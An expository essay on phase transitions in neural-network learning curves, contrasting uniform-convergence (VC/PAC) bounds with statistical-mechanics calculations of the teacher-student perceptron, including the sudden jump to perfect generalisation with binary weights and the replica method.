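# Phase transitions in learning curves: the statistical mechanics of sudden generalisation and the limits of uniform-convergence bounds

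## Learning curves, uniform-convergence bounds and the teacher-student model

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a trained model's error rate on new data against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a survey by Viering and Loog (2021), reports that measured curves often follow a power law or an exponential, though some wiggle and some get worse with more data. Around 1990, physicists who had been working on disordered magnets calculated that the error of a few very simple neural networks should stay well above zero until the number of examples reaches a critical value, then drop all at once. Physicists call this kind of change a phase transition, and the freezing of water is a familiar example.

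Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how many examples a learner needs, had no such drop in its formulas, but its theorems didn't rule one out. The two theories address different questions about the same curve, and most of the confusion between them comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to the other.

### A perceptron that ranks numbers

*Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (Engel and Van den Broeck, 2001) opens with a perceptron example small enough to check by brute force. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, is a single unit that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The one in the example has 20 inputs, which hold two ten-digit binary numbers side by side, and it should output +1 when the left number is larger.

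One set of weights that does this perfectly is 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the left number, and the same values with minus signs for the right, but the learner starts from random weights. It receives some number of inputs, drawn at random from the 2^20 (roughly a million) possible ones, together with the right answers. It goes through these examples repeatedly, adjusting its weights slightly whenever it gets one wrong, until it gets all of them right.

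The training error is the fraction of training examples that the learner answers wrongly. Here it ends at zero, which alone proves little because a learner could also reach zero by memorising. The quantity of interest is the generalisation error ε, the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example from the same source. In this toy case one can compute it exactly by running through all million inputs. With no training examples, ε is 0.5, the same as guessing. After a few hundred it is already small, even though the learner has seen well under a thousandth of the possible inputs. Any single training set might be lucky or unlucky, so Engel and Van den Broeck averaged ε over 1,000 of them. The learning curve is this average plotted against the number of examples.

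The curve has this shape because the leading digits settle most comparisons. Two random binary numbers agree in their first three digits only one time in eight, and a guess then succeeds half the time, so a learner with only the six weights for those digits right already answers 15 out of 16 inputs correctly. Learning is slow in the tail of the curve because few examples depend on the last digits.

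(Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and it is a different thing: there the data stay the same and only the optimisation advances.)

### What learning theory had established by 1989

A learner can see its training error but not its generalisation error. When can it trust the one as a guide to the other?

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) counted a class of concepts as learnable only if some algorithm succeeds for every target in the class and every distribution of examples, with the distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature". The algorithm must, with high probability, output a rule that is rarely wrong, and must do so in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. This framework is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

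Suppose a learner has a finite set F of hypotheses, one of which is the target, and picks any hypothesis in F that agrees with all P training examples.

1. A hypothesis with generalisation error ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it survives P independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP).
2. There are at most |F| hypotheses with error above ε, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |F|·e^(−εP).
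3. Set this equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε: with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving hypothesis has ε ≤ ln(|F|/δ)/P.

The argument does not depend on the distribution or the target. A perceptron with N weights, each either +1 or −1, has 2^N possible settings, so for large N the bound is about 0.69·N/P. With as many examples as weights, the bound is 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing and therefore uninformative. With ten examples per weight, it is about 7 per cent. Plotted against P, the bound is a smooth hyperbola.

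The counting fails when the weights are real numbers, because |F| is then infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published a way round this before Valiant's paper, in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They started from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the observed frequency of an event approaches its probability as trials accumulate. That is enough to judge one hypothesis fixed in advance. But a learner chooses its hypothesis after looking at the data, and among very many hypotheses some will look good by luck. We therefore want training error to be close to generalisation error for every hypothesis in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence.

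Their idea was to count behaviours on the sample and forget about the hypotheses themselves. Two perceptrons with slightly different weights that label all the sample points alike are, for this purpose, one. Let m(r) be the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on r points. For a threshold on a line ("everything left of a") it is r + 1; for a rich enough class it is 2^r, every labelling there is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that nothing lies in between: m(r) either equals 2^r for all r or stays below a fixed power of r plus one. They also proved that the probability of finding any hypothesis whose two errors differ by more than ε is at most

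4·m(2P)·e^(−ε²P/8)

once P is at least 2/ε². If m grows only as a power, the exponential eventually wins, whatever the distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had these results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, long before most computer scientists took notice.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points, but cannot pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have d = 4. Half-spaces in n dimensions, which are perceptrons with n inputs and an adjustable threshold, have d = n + 1, the number of adjustable parameters. The class of all finite unions of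 intervals has infinite d.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, leaving aside computing time, trivial classes and some measure-theoretic technicalities, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when d is finite. They also showed that any learner that fits all its examples reaches error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once P is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log(13/ε), with logarithms to base 2.

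Ignoring logarithms, the theory gives two rates at which the bound on error falls with the number of examples, P. If the class contains the target, a learner that fits all its training data has error at most of order d/P. If it does not, the learner that minimises training error has error at most of order √(d/P) above that of the best hypothesis in the class. The square root comes from sampling noise. The training error of a hypothesis that is wrong 20 per cent of the time differs from 20 per cent by roughly 1/√P, whereas when the target is in the class, a single mistake is enough to show that a hypothesis is not the target.

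Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended this to networks of several threshold units. They showed that d is at most of order W times the logarithm of the number of units, where W is the total number of weights. Their sufficient number of examples is about three million for a network with 1,000 weights and 50 units at 90 per cent accuracy. They called their constant an overestimate, dropped it along with the logarithm, and arrived at a rule of thumb of ten examples per weight for the same accuracy. This rule matched one that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice.

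### Upper bounds, read as forecasts

These theorems hold for every distribution, every target in the class and every learner that fits its data. The drawback of this generality is that the bounds must be large enough to cover the worst possible distribution.

The construction takes d points that the class can label in every possible way and spreads all the probability equally over them. A learner that has seen only half of these points can only guess the labels of the rest, since every labelling of them is still possible. Blumer and colleagues used this to show that the number of examples must grow in proportion to d. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1988), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, improved the result to a lower bound of order d/ε. This differs from the upper bound only by a logarithmic factor, so the worst-case theory was nearly complete.

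The distribution-free bound is tight for the worst distribution, which can change with P, whereas a learning curve describes a single fixed distribution as the number of examples P grows. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that if the learning curves for all possible distributions are drawn on one plot, the distribution-free theory describes only their upper envelope. Every curve underneath can fall exponentially while the envelope falls like 1/P, as happens for a finite class F. If the smallest error among the wrong hypotheses is ε₀, the probability that any of them fits all P examples is at most |F|(1 − ε₀)^P, which shrinks exponentially with P once the distribution is fixed.

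Many readers expected real learning curves to look like d/P. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that the universal bounds "can give the impression" that the true behaviour is also universal. The near-match between upper and lower bounds probably contributed, because it is easy to forget that the lower bound is for a worst-case distribution. Rules of thumb such as ten examples per weight probably did too, since they treat a worst-case guarantee as an estimate of typical behaviour. When experiments disagreed with the bounds, some theorists replaced d with a smaller, distribution-dependent quantity, which lowers the curve but keeps it a hyperbola.

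An upper bound of this kind is compatible with almost any curve beneath it, including one that drops suddenly. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990) found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that the error can drop discontinuously to zero for the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1, the class used as an illustration above.

### A teacher, a student and a fixed distribution

Learning theorists had already considered dropping the requirement that guarantees hold for every distribution. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, built on work by Benedek and Itai, who had characterised which classes are learnable when the distribution is fixed. The physicists gave up more generality. They fixed the distribution, usually choosing a simple one in which each input component is an independent random number,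 and they either fixed the target or drew it at random from a known family. They then studied typical behaviour, meaning what happens for nearly all training sets when the network is large.

Their standard set-up is the teacher-student model. One network, the teacher, has weights hidden from the student and labels P random inputs. A second network, the student, adjusts its own weights to match those labels. Because the experimenter knows the teacher's weights, they can measure exactly what the student has learned by the overlap R, which is the scalar product of the two weight vectors after each is scaled to length one. R is 1 when the student and teacher are identical and close to 0 when the student has learned nothing.

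For two perceptrons without thresholds, R fixes the generalisation error completely. Suppose the inputs are spherically symmetric, with no direction more likely than another. Whether student and teacher agree on an input depends only on the part of it that lies in the plane spanned by their two weight vectors, and the direction of that part is uniform around the circle. Each network answers +1 on the half of the circle nearest its own vector. If the angle between the vectors is θ, the two half-circles fail to match on two opposite wedges of angle θ each. The probability of disagreement is therefore 2θ/2π, and since cos θ = R,

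ε = arccos(R)/π.

Unrelated vectors give ε = 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The error falls steeply as R approaches 1, from 14 per cent at R = 0.9 to 4.5 per cent at R = 0.99. Inputs of ±1 are not exactly spherically symmetric, but the central limit theorem leads to the same formula for large N as long as a few weights don't dominate the sum.

Then there is the question of how large. Keep the number of examples fixed and let the network grow, and the student learns nothing. Keep the network fixed and let the examples grow, and the interesting part of the curve gets squeezed against the axis. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in their lecture notes *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of sending the number of examples P and the number of weights N to infinity together while the sample ratio α = P/N stays fixed. This is the thermodynamic limit.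 The same limit gives physicists a sharp freezing point for water without having to track every molecule. It also suits practical talk about data, as Haussler and colleagues noted, since experimenters already speak of having half as many examples as parameters, or ten times as many. (It also sets the physicists' problem apart from that of Bousquet and colleagues, whose class of hypotheses stays the same as the examples accumulate.)

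Most of the calculations concern two versions of the perceptron. The continuous-weight perceptron has real weights and a weight vector of fixed length, so its possible students cover the surface of a sphere. The binary-weight perceptron has weights of +1 or −1, so its possible students are the 2^N corners of a hypercube.

In either case, the label on each example rules out all students on one side of a plane through the origin. The remaining students, which agree with the teacher on all training examples, form the version space. The teacher is always among them. With continuous weights, the version space is a single convex patch that shrinks as examples arrive. With binary weights, it consists of the corners that lie inside that patch, and moving from one to another by flipping one weight at a time may require passing through corners that fit the data badly. Lucibello and Malatesta point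 to this as the reason the binary problem is hard for algorithms.

The size of the version space is a product of many random factors, one for each cut, and the average of such a product is misleading. For example, the product of N random numbers drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 has an average of 1.5^N, but its typical value is near 1.47^N. The average is about 2.6 times the typical value at N = 50 and roughly 200 million times at N = 1,000, because a few unusually large products dominate it. Averaging the logarithm instead gives the typical size, but this is much harder to do. The replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, is designed to calculate that average.

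### Energy, entropy and the two kinds of transition

A theory of the typical student also needs a rule for how the student picks its weights. Physicists mostly chose one that makes the mathematics tractable. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) assumed a noisy training process that ends in a Gibbs distribution. In the simplest version, the energy E of a student is the number of training examples it gets wrong, and the learner picks a student with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The temperature T sets how far the learner tolerates mistakes. At T = 1, five extra errors make a student about 150 times less likely. At very high T, the data hardly matter. At T = 0, only students with the fewest errors remain. If the teacher's rule is also within the student's reach, the learner picks at random from the version space and is called the Gibbs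 learner. It stands in for a learner that fits its data and has no other preferences, although nobody trains a network quite this way.

Students close to the teacher make few mistakes, so each has low energy and a high probability. But they are vastly outnumbered by students nearly at right angles to the teacher. The entropy S at a given overlap is the logarithm of the number of students with that overlap. Their total probability weight is their number, e^S, times the weight of each, e^(−E/T), which equals e^(−(E − TS)/T). The quantity E − TS is the free energy. Both E and S grow in proportion to N, so in a large network the overlap with the lowest free energy has almost all the probability. The learning curve shows how this overlap changes as α grows.

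The continuous-weight perceptron shows this in a few lines if the temperature is high and the examples are correspondingly many. Each student's training error is then practically equal to its generalisation error, so E = P·ε(R). Students with overlap R lie on a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − R²), which gives an entropy of ½·ln(1 − R²) per weight. Writing a for α/T, the free energy per weight, divided by T, is

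a·arccos(R)/π − ½·ln(1 − R²).

Setting its derivative to zero gives R = a/√(a² + π²). This is the only minimum, and it moves steadily from R = 0 towards R = 1 as a grows. The error is 0.5 at a = 0, 0.25 at a = π and about 0.1 at a = 10, after which it is close to 1/a. So in this case the error the physicists calculate falls as 1/P, as the bound does. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991) contrasts such gradual curves with those of two perceptrons that have discrete weights and learn suddenly.

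Sudden learning becomes possible when the free energy has two minima, say one at a mediocre overlap and one at R = 1. As α grows, the higher-overlap minimum falls relative to the other. At a critical α the two are equally deep, and beyond it the higher-overlap minimum is the lower one, so the error jumps without passing through the values in between, which is a first-order transition. The poor minimum survives as a local minimum, and a learner that improves by small steps can stay in it for a very long time, much as clean water can stay liquid below 0 °C. The poor minimum disappears only at a larger α, called the spinodal.

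In a continuous transition, the lowest point itself changes qualitatively at a critical α, with no second valley to jump to. For example, the valley can split in two, so that an overlap that was exactly zero gradually starts to grow. The error curve then has a kink or some other change of form, but no step.

A jump of this kind exists only in the thermodynamic limit. With finite N, both valleys keep some probability, and the average error mixes the two. Suppose their free energies, measured in units of T, differ by 0.01 per weight. With 50 weights, the odds in favour of the deeper valley are e^0.5, less than two to one, and the average error is somewhere in the middle. With 2,000 weights, the odds are e^20, about 500 million to one. The range of α over which the network switches from one valley to the other therefore narrows as N grows, though chance differences between training sets blur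 the transition further. Since P is a whole number, the learning curve of any actual network is also a row of separate points and cannot have a discontinuity in the mathematical sense. A simulation can show only a steep fall that gets steeper with N.

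## A perceptron with binary weights jumps to zero error (1987–1990)

Research on memory led to the discovery of the jump. In the 1980s many physicists were studying networks of N units in which every unit receives the outputs of all the others through adjustable weights. Such a network stores a pattern, a list of N values of +1 or −1, if its weights keep the units at those values once they are set. Each unit therefore acts as a perceptron whose weights must give the correct sign for all P patterns at once. The patterns in these studies were random, so the correct signs were random too and there was no rule to learn.

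The best-known method for setting the weights, Hebb's rule, raises the weight between two units for every pattern in which they have the same value and lowers it for every pattern in which they differ. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, put its capacity at about 0.14 patterns per unit. This figure applies only to Hebb's rule and doesn't establish how many patterns the best possible weights could store.

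### Gardner's volume

Gardner (1987) showed how to calculate the best possible capacity without specifying a rule for setting the weights. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, describes the idea as calculating what fraction of the space of all possible weight vectors stores all P patterns. Physicists now call this fraction the Gardner volume. Each added pattern shrinks it, and the capacity is the sample ratio α = P/N at which it reaches zero. As with the version space, averaging the logarithm of the volume gives its typical value, and Gardner used the replica method to calculate that average.

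For continuous weights the answer is 2 patterns per weight. One can check this by a much older count, which Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, traces to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli in 1852. If no N of the points are linearly dependent, the number of ways in which a perceptron with N weights can label P points is

2·[C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Divide by the 2^P labellings there are, and the result is the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. With P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, and "at most N − 1 heads" is exactly as likely as "at least N heads", so a perceptron can produce half of all labellings. Well below P = 2N it can produce nearly all of them, and well above nearly none. Kinzel's example is 250 randomly labelled points in 200 dimensions, where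 the probability that no perceptron fits is about 4 in 10^23.

The coin-tossing count works only for continuous weights. Gardner's volume can also be calculated when the weights are restricted, and the most important restriction was the strictest, weights of +1 or −1. In this case the "volume" is the number of corners of the hypercube that store every pattern.

An easy upper limit comes first. Any one corner gives the right sign for a random pattern half the time, so it stores all P patterns with probability 2^−P, and the average number of successful corners is 2^N·2^−P. With more patterns than weights this average vanishes, so the capacity is at most 1. An earlier calculation by Gardner and the physicist Bernard Derrida had given 4/π, or about 1.27, which is above the limit and so can't be right. Krauth and Mézard corrected it to 0.83. (The average reaches 1 at a higher α than the typical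 number does, because a few lucky sets of patterns dominate it.)

How the solutions run out matters for learning. With continuous weights, solutions crowd together as patterns are added, and their volume shrinks to a point at α = 2. With binary weights, the number of solutions falls to almost nothing while any two of them still have a typical overlap of only 0.56. Krauth and Mézard give a simple geometric reason. The continuous solutions fill a patch of the sphere, over which the 2^N corners are scattered. Once the patch covers only about 2^−N of the surface, it should hold about one corner. By Gardner's formula, this happens at α = 0.85, quite close to the true capacity. The patch is still wide there, since two typical points in it have an overlap of about 0.5.

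### From storing patterns to learning a rule

Storing random labels doesn't help a network predict the label of a new pattern, but some physicists were already studying generalisation. Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) applied statistical mechanics to networks of logic gates that learn a function from examples. Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) treated all trained networks with the same architecture as one statistical population and used it to calculate the probability of a correct prediction on a new example. They also estimated, for a simple case, how many examples are needed for good generalisation. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992) derived the same theory without statistical mechanics in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*.

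Gardner's memory problem becomes a learning problem when a teacher perceptron, rather than a coin toss, supplies the labels. The volume is then the version space, the set of students that agree with the teacher on every example, and it always contains the teacher. Once the examples have ruled out every other binary student, only the teacher remains and the error is zero. If the last students to be ruled out are still far from the teacher, the error drops to zero without taking intermediate values.

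Three papers found this jump within about a year. *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (Gardner and Derrida, 1989) appeared in a journal issue in memory of Gardner, who had died in 1988. Györgyi (1990) followed with *First-order transition to perfect generalization in a neural network with binary synapses*. Sompolinsky and colleagues studied learning with noise and found that the perfect state coexists with a poor one over a middle range of training-set sizes. By contrast, they found that if the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them, the generalisation error eventually falls as one over the number of examples.

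For a student that fits all its examples, the jump comes at α ≈ 1.245. According to the equations in Lucibello and Malatesta's lecture notes, the error there drops from roughly a quarter to zero. A student with 1,000 weights therefore still gets about one new example in four wrong after 1,200 examples, but after 1,300 it should have the teacher's weights exactly, although the transition is less sharp in a finite network. The figure of 1.245 comes from a replica calculation, but proofs of perfect generalisation at somewhat higher ratios soon followed. Baum and Lyuu proved it at 2.0821 in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), and Lyuu and Rivin proved it for any ratio above 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*.

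### Why one example per weight is not enough

The jump to zero error cannot happen below α = 1, whatever the algorithm and however long it runs. The teacher is one of 2^N possible weight vectors, so identifying it takes N bits, and each label of +1 or −1 carries at most one bit. A given set of P inputs can be labelled in at most 2^P ways, so a learner that sees only those labels can produce at most 2^P different students. If all teachers are equally likely, the learner finds the right one with probability at most 2^(P−N), which is 2^−100 for 1,000 weights and 900 examples.

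The same argument limits how close a student can get to the teacher without matching it exactly. Only a limited number of teachers have an overlap above, say, 0.9 with any one of the 2^P possible students. For a typical teacher to be that close to its student, the groups of teachers around all the students must together cover most of the 2^N teachers. For α = 0.5, a student with binary weights therefore can't have an overlap above about 0.78 with a typical teacher, so its error is at least 21 per cent.

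The jump comes at 1.245·N examples rather than N because a label supplies a full bit only if the learner can't predict it better than chance. The first label rules out exactly half the students. Later, the remaining students agree on many inputs, and a label that most of them already predict rules out few of them. On average, a new example removes a share of the remaining students equal to the error of a student picked at random from the version space, which is about a quarter just before the jump. Over the whole of training, the 1.245·N labels supply N bits, or about 0.8 bits per label.

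### The calculation at high temperature

In the high-temperature limit, which Seung and colleagues introduced for this problem, one can see the cause of the jump without using the replica method. The learner is very noisy, the sample ratio α grows along with the temperature T, and only a = α/T matters. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, sums up the regime as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". With so many examples, the chance details of the training set average out.

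The numbers that follow are values of a, not of α. At T = 10, for instance, a = 1.7 means roughly 17 examples per weight. The noisy learner needs far more data than one that fits every example, so these values are not directly comparable with 1.245.

The error term in the free energy is the same as for continuous weights. For the entropy, count the students. A binary student with overlap R has the same weight as the teacher in N(1+R)/2 places and the opposite weight in N(1−R)/2 places. The number of such students is the number of ways to choose the places where they differ, and for large N the logarithm of that number, divided by N, is

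s(R) = −x·ln x − (1−x)·ln(1−x), where x = (1−R)/2 is the share of weights that differ.

This is ln 2, about 0.69, at R = 0, where nearly all students are. It is 0 at R = 1, where there is only the teacher. The free energy per weight, divided by T, is then

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R),

and the typical student sits where f is lowest. At R = 1 both terms vanish, so f(1) = 0 for every a. This makes comparison easy: the teacher is the favoured state as soon as f is positive everywhere else.

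#### The teacher is always a local minimum

Near the teacher, at R = 1 − δ, the error grows as √(2δ)/π, because a small angle is proportional to the square root of the loss in overlap. The entropy grows only as (δ/2)·(1 + ln(2/δ)). For any positive a, the error term is therefore larger than the entropy when δ is small enough. At a = 1 and δ = 0.0001, for example, the error term is 0.0045 and the entropy is 0.0005. So f rises as R falls from 1, and the teacher is a local minimum of f at every positive a, even when there is hardly any data.

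This is perhaps easier to see by flipping weights. With 1,000 weights, a = 1 and normally distributed inputs, a student that differs from the teacher in one weight gets 2 per cent of inputs wrong. The error is this large because many inputs give the teacher a sum close to zero, and a small change in the sum is enough to reverse its sign. In the exponent of the Gibbs distribution, this error subtracts a·N·ε, or about 20, while the choice of 1,000 different weights to flip adds ln 1,000, or 6.9. The teacher is therefore about half a million times as probable as all its one-flip neighbours together. As N grows, the subtracted term grows as √N but the added term only as ln N. No other student is nearer to the teacher than these neighbours, because a binary weight can't be partly flipped.

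#### The second valley

Further away, entropy can win. To find the other low point, set the slope of f to zero. The slope of the entropy is −artanh(R), where artanh(R) = ½·ln((1+R)/(1−R)), and the slope of the error is −1/(π√(1−R²)). The two balance when

a = π·√(1−R²)·artanh(R).

The right-hand side rises from 0 at R = 0 to a maximum of 2.082 at R = 0.834, then falls back to 0 at R = 1. Every a below 2.082 therefore has two solutions. The one with the smaller overlap is a local minimum of f, where students only partly match the teacher, and the one with the larger overlap is the local maximum between this minimum and the teacher. Above a = 2.082, which is called the spinodal, there is no solution, and f decreases all the way from R = 0 to the teacher at R = 1.

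What remains is to find where the two valleys are equally deep, which takes a numerical solution of f(R) = 0 at the bottom of the poor valley. It gives a ≈ 1.696, with R = 0.58. (Biehl and Kinzel both quote 1.69.)

| a | Overlap in the poor valley | Error there | f there (teacher: 0) | Favoured state | Error with continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 44.9% | −0.456 | poor | 45.0% |
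| 1.0 | 0.32 | 39.5% | −0.245 | poor | 40.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33.3% | −0.062 | poor | 35.8% |
| 1.696 | 0.58 | 30.3% | 0 | equal | 34.2% |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 28.5% | +0.031 | teacher | 33.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 23.8% | +0.083 | teacher | 32.0% |
| 2.082 | 0.83 | 18.6% | +0.101 | teacher (spinodal) | 31.4% |
| 2.2 | no valley | – | – | teacher | 30.6% |

In equilibrium the student's error falls gradually from 50 to 30 per cent as a rises to 1.696, then drops to zero. The mediocre students are still improving at much the same pace at that point. The jump occurs because the number of students at each overlap is fixed, while the penalty for their errors grows with the data. At 1.696, the combined probability of the mediocre students has fallen to that of the single student that makes no errors.

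Kinzel points out that this sudden recognition of the rule occurs even though the training is very noisy. The first few flips raise the error so steeply that the student does not keep flipping a few weights at random for ever, even though one might expect this at high temperature.

### Continuous weights have no second valley

For continuous weights the entropy is ½·ln(1−R²), which gives the smooth curve derived earlier. At small a, the errors for continuous weights (last column of the table) are almost the same as those for binary weights, so the early part of a learning curve gives little indication of whether a jump to zero error will follow.

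The binary and continuous cases differ near the teacher. As R approaches 1, the binary entropy falls only to zero, because the last step to the teacher removes only the choice of which few weights are wrong. The continuous entropy, ½·ln(1−R²), falls without limit, because matching the teacher exactly requires infinitely many digits of every weight, and the students that do so occupy zero volume. With continuous weights, the free energy therefore goes to plus infinity at R = 1 and has no minimum at the teacher.

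The condition for zero slope shows the same thing for the whole range of R. With continuous weights it reads

a = π·R/√(1−R²),

and the right-hand side only ever climbs, from 0 to infinity. Each a therefore has exactly one R and each R has its a, so the error passes through every value on the way down without ever reaching zero. In the binary case the corresponding expression climbs and then comes down again, and all overlaps from 0.58 up to 1 are missing from the equilibrium curve.

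Close to the teacher, the gain in accuracy from a further small step grows as 1/√(1−R²) for both kinds of weights. For continuous weights, the loss of entropy from the same step grows faster, as 1/(1−R²), so the student always stops short of the teacher. For binary weights, the loss grows only logarithmically, more slowly than the gain, so a student past the ridge moves all the way to the teacher.

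The jump here came from the relation between error and entropy near the target. A few wrong weights raise the error sharply, and too few weight vectors lie that close to the target to offset the increase. Having finitely many hypotheses does not by itself guarantee a jump, nor do real-valued weights by themselves rule one out.

### Staying in the poor state

Between a = 1.696 and 2.082, a student in equilibrium is more likely to match the teacher than to remain in the poorly generalising state, but a student that starts from random weights is separated from the teacher by a free-energy barrier. Physicists call the poorly generalising state metastable in this range.

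The free energy gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose training flips one weight at a time, with noise set by the temperature. At high temperature only the overlap R matters, so the student effectively takes a random walk in R and must climb the ridge by chance to reach the teacher. At the crossing, the top of the ridge is at R = 0.96 and lies 0.055 per weight above the poor valley. The waiting time then grows roughly as e^(0.055·N), a factor of about 250 for 100 weights and about 10^24 for 1,000. A large network will therefore in practice never find the teacher, though a small one will find it soon after it becomes the favoured state.

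More data lowers the ridge. At a = 2.0 its height is 0.005 per weight, and the factor for 1,000 weights falls to a few hundred. At the spinodal the ridge disappears, and even a very large network reaches the teacher without waiting for a chance fluctuation. A slow learner's error curve therefore follows the poor valley past the equilibrium jump, down to 19 per cent at a = 2.082, and then drops to zero. For the student that fits every example, Lucibello and Malatesta put the corresponding range at 1.245 to 1.492 examples per weight. The estimate above assumes one particular kind of training, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could find the teacher sooner.

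The learning curve is different when the student starts at the teacher's weights and examples are taken away. Since the teacher has its own valley at every positive a, a large network stays at zero error well below a = 1.696, even though most of the probability there belongs to the mediocre students. At a = 1 the ridge on this side is still 0.014 per weight high, enough to lengthen the escape time of a network of 1,000 weights by a factor of about two million. Two networks with the same architecture, temperature and number of examples can thus have errors of zero and 40 per cent, depending only on where they started. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it also occurs in magnets that stay magnetised after the field is removed. Biehl notes that Monte Carlo simulations of training, which imitate the noisy flipping of weights, have reproduced such effects.

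Sompolinsky and colleagues identified the poor state at lower temperatures as a spin glass rather than a single valley. The term comes from disordered magnets, which get caught in one of very many unrelated arrangements, each lower in energy than its neighbours. Here, chance details of the training set, which average out in the high-temperature limit, make some mediocre students fit the examples unusually well. Few small changes to such a student would improve its fit.

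## The replica theory sorts learners by the shape of their curves (1990–1993)

Differences between training sets average out at high temperature, but at zero temperature, with only about one example per weight, the surviving students depend heavily on which examples were drawn. The replica method accounts for this dependence, and in the early 1990s physicists used it to calculate the learning curves of one kind of perceptron after another.

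### From a logarithm to groups of students

Let Z be the number of students in the version space if the weights are binary, or the volume of the version space if they are continuous. The typical value of Z is e^(Nφ), where φ is the average of ln Z over random examples, divided by N. Physicists call φ the entropy of the version space. This average is very hard to compute directly because, with binary weights, ln Z is the logarithm of a sum over 2^N students.

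Powers of Z are easier. When n is small, Z^n is close to 1 + n·ln Z, so

⟨ln Z⟩ = the limit of (⟨Z^n⟩ − 1)/n as n goes to 0,

where the angle brackets mean an average over training sets. This looks no simpler until n is a whole number. Z² is then the number of ordered pairs of students that both fit all the examples, Z³ the number of triples, and so on. The n students in such a group are the replicas. The plan is to find a formula for ⟨Z^n⟩ at n = 1, 2, 3 and upwards, and then let n shrink to zero in the formula. Lucibello and Malatesta do this in four steps.

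1. Average over the examples. Take n students and the teacher, and give them all the same random input. For large N their n + 1 weighted sums follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between any two sums is the overlap between the two weight vectors. The probability that all n students agree with the teacher therefore depends only on the overlaps. For P independent examples, raise it to the power P.
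2. Sort the groups by their overlaps. These are the overlap q between two students and the overlap R between a student and the teacher, which physicists call order parameters. The number of groups with given overlaps grows exponentially with N.
3. Keep the dominant term. ⟨Z^n⟩ is now a sum of terms e^(N·S), where S is the logarithm of the number of groups, per weight, plus α times the logarithm of the probability of fitting one example. For large N the term with the largest S outweighs all the others. This is the saddle-point method.
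4. Guess the pattern of the overlaps. Each pair of replicas has its own q. Since the replicas are interchangeable, the simplest guess is that every pair has the same q and every student the same R. With this guess, called replica symmetry, S becomes a formula in which n can go to zero.

A problem with 2^N students and a random training set has become a search for the right values of q, R and their two auxiliary variables.

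### The teacher as one more student

The search gets simpler still because q and R are equal. Suppose the teacher is drawn at random from all 2^N weight vectors and the student sees only the labelled examples. Every member of the version space is then equally likely to be the teacher, since each was equally likely at the start and would have produced the same labels. The overlap between the teacher and a random member therefore has the same statistics as the overlap between two random members. *Weight space structure and analysis using a finite replica number* (2009) uses the same idea when it treats the teacher as an extra replica.

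The equality holds only if the student's assumptions match how the labels were generated. With random labels there is no rule to find, so R = 0. But the students that fit those labels still resemble one another, so q is above zero.

For binary weights, Lucibello and Malatesta arrive at two equations. Write h for the auxiliary variable that remains, z for a random number from the standard normal distribution, and H(x) for the probability that such a number exceeds x. Then

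R = ⟨tanh(h + √h·z)⟩

h = α/(π√(1−R²)) · ⟨1/H(z·√(R/(1+R)))⟩,

where the brackets now mean an average over z. The equations describe a single weight that receives a noisy hint about its correct sign. In the top equation, h is the strength of the hint, √h·z is the noise from the particular training set, and R measures how well the weight does with that hint. The bottom equation gives the strength of the hint that α examples per weight provide when students already have overlap R with the teacher.

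Perfect learning, with R = 1 and h infinite, solves the equations at every α and has zero entropy, because the teacher is a single student. Another solution has R below 1. Its entropy per weight falls from ln 2 at α = 0, where all 2^N students are possible, to zero at α ≈ 1.245. Solving the equations there gives R ≈ 0.69 and an error of about 26 per cent. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the examples below 1.245, and above it the teacher is typically the only one that does.

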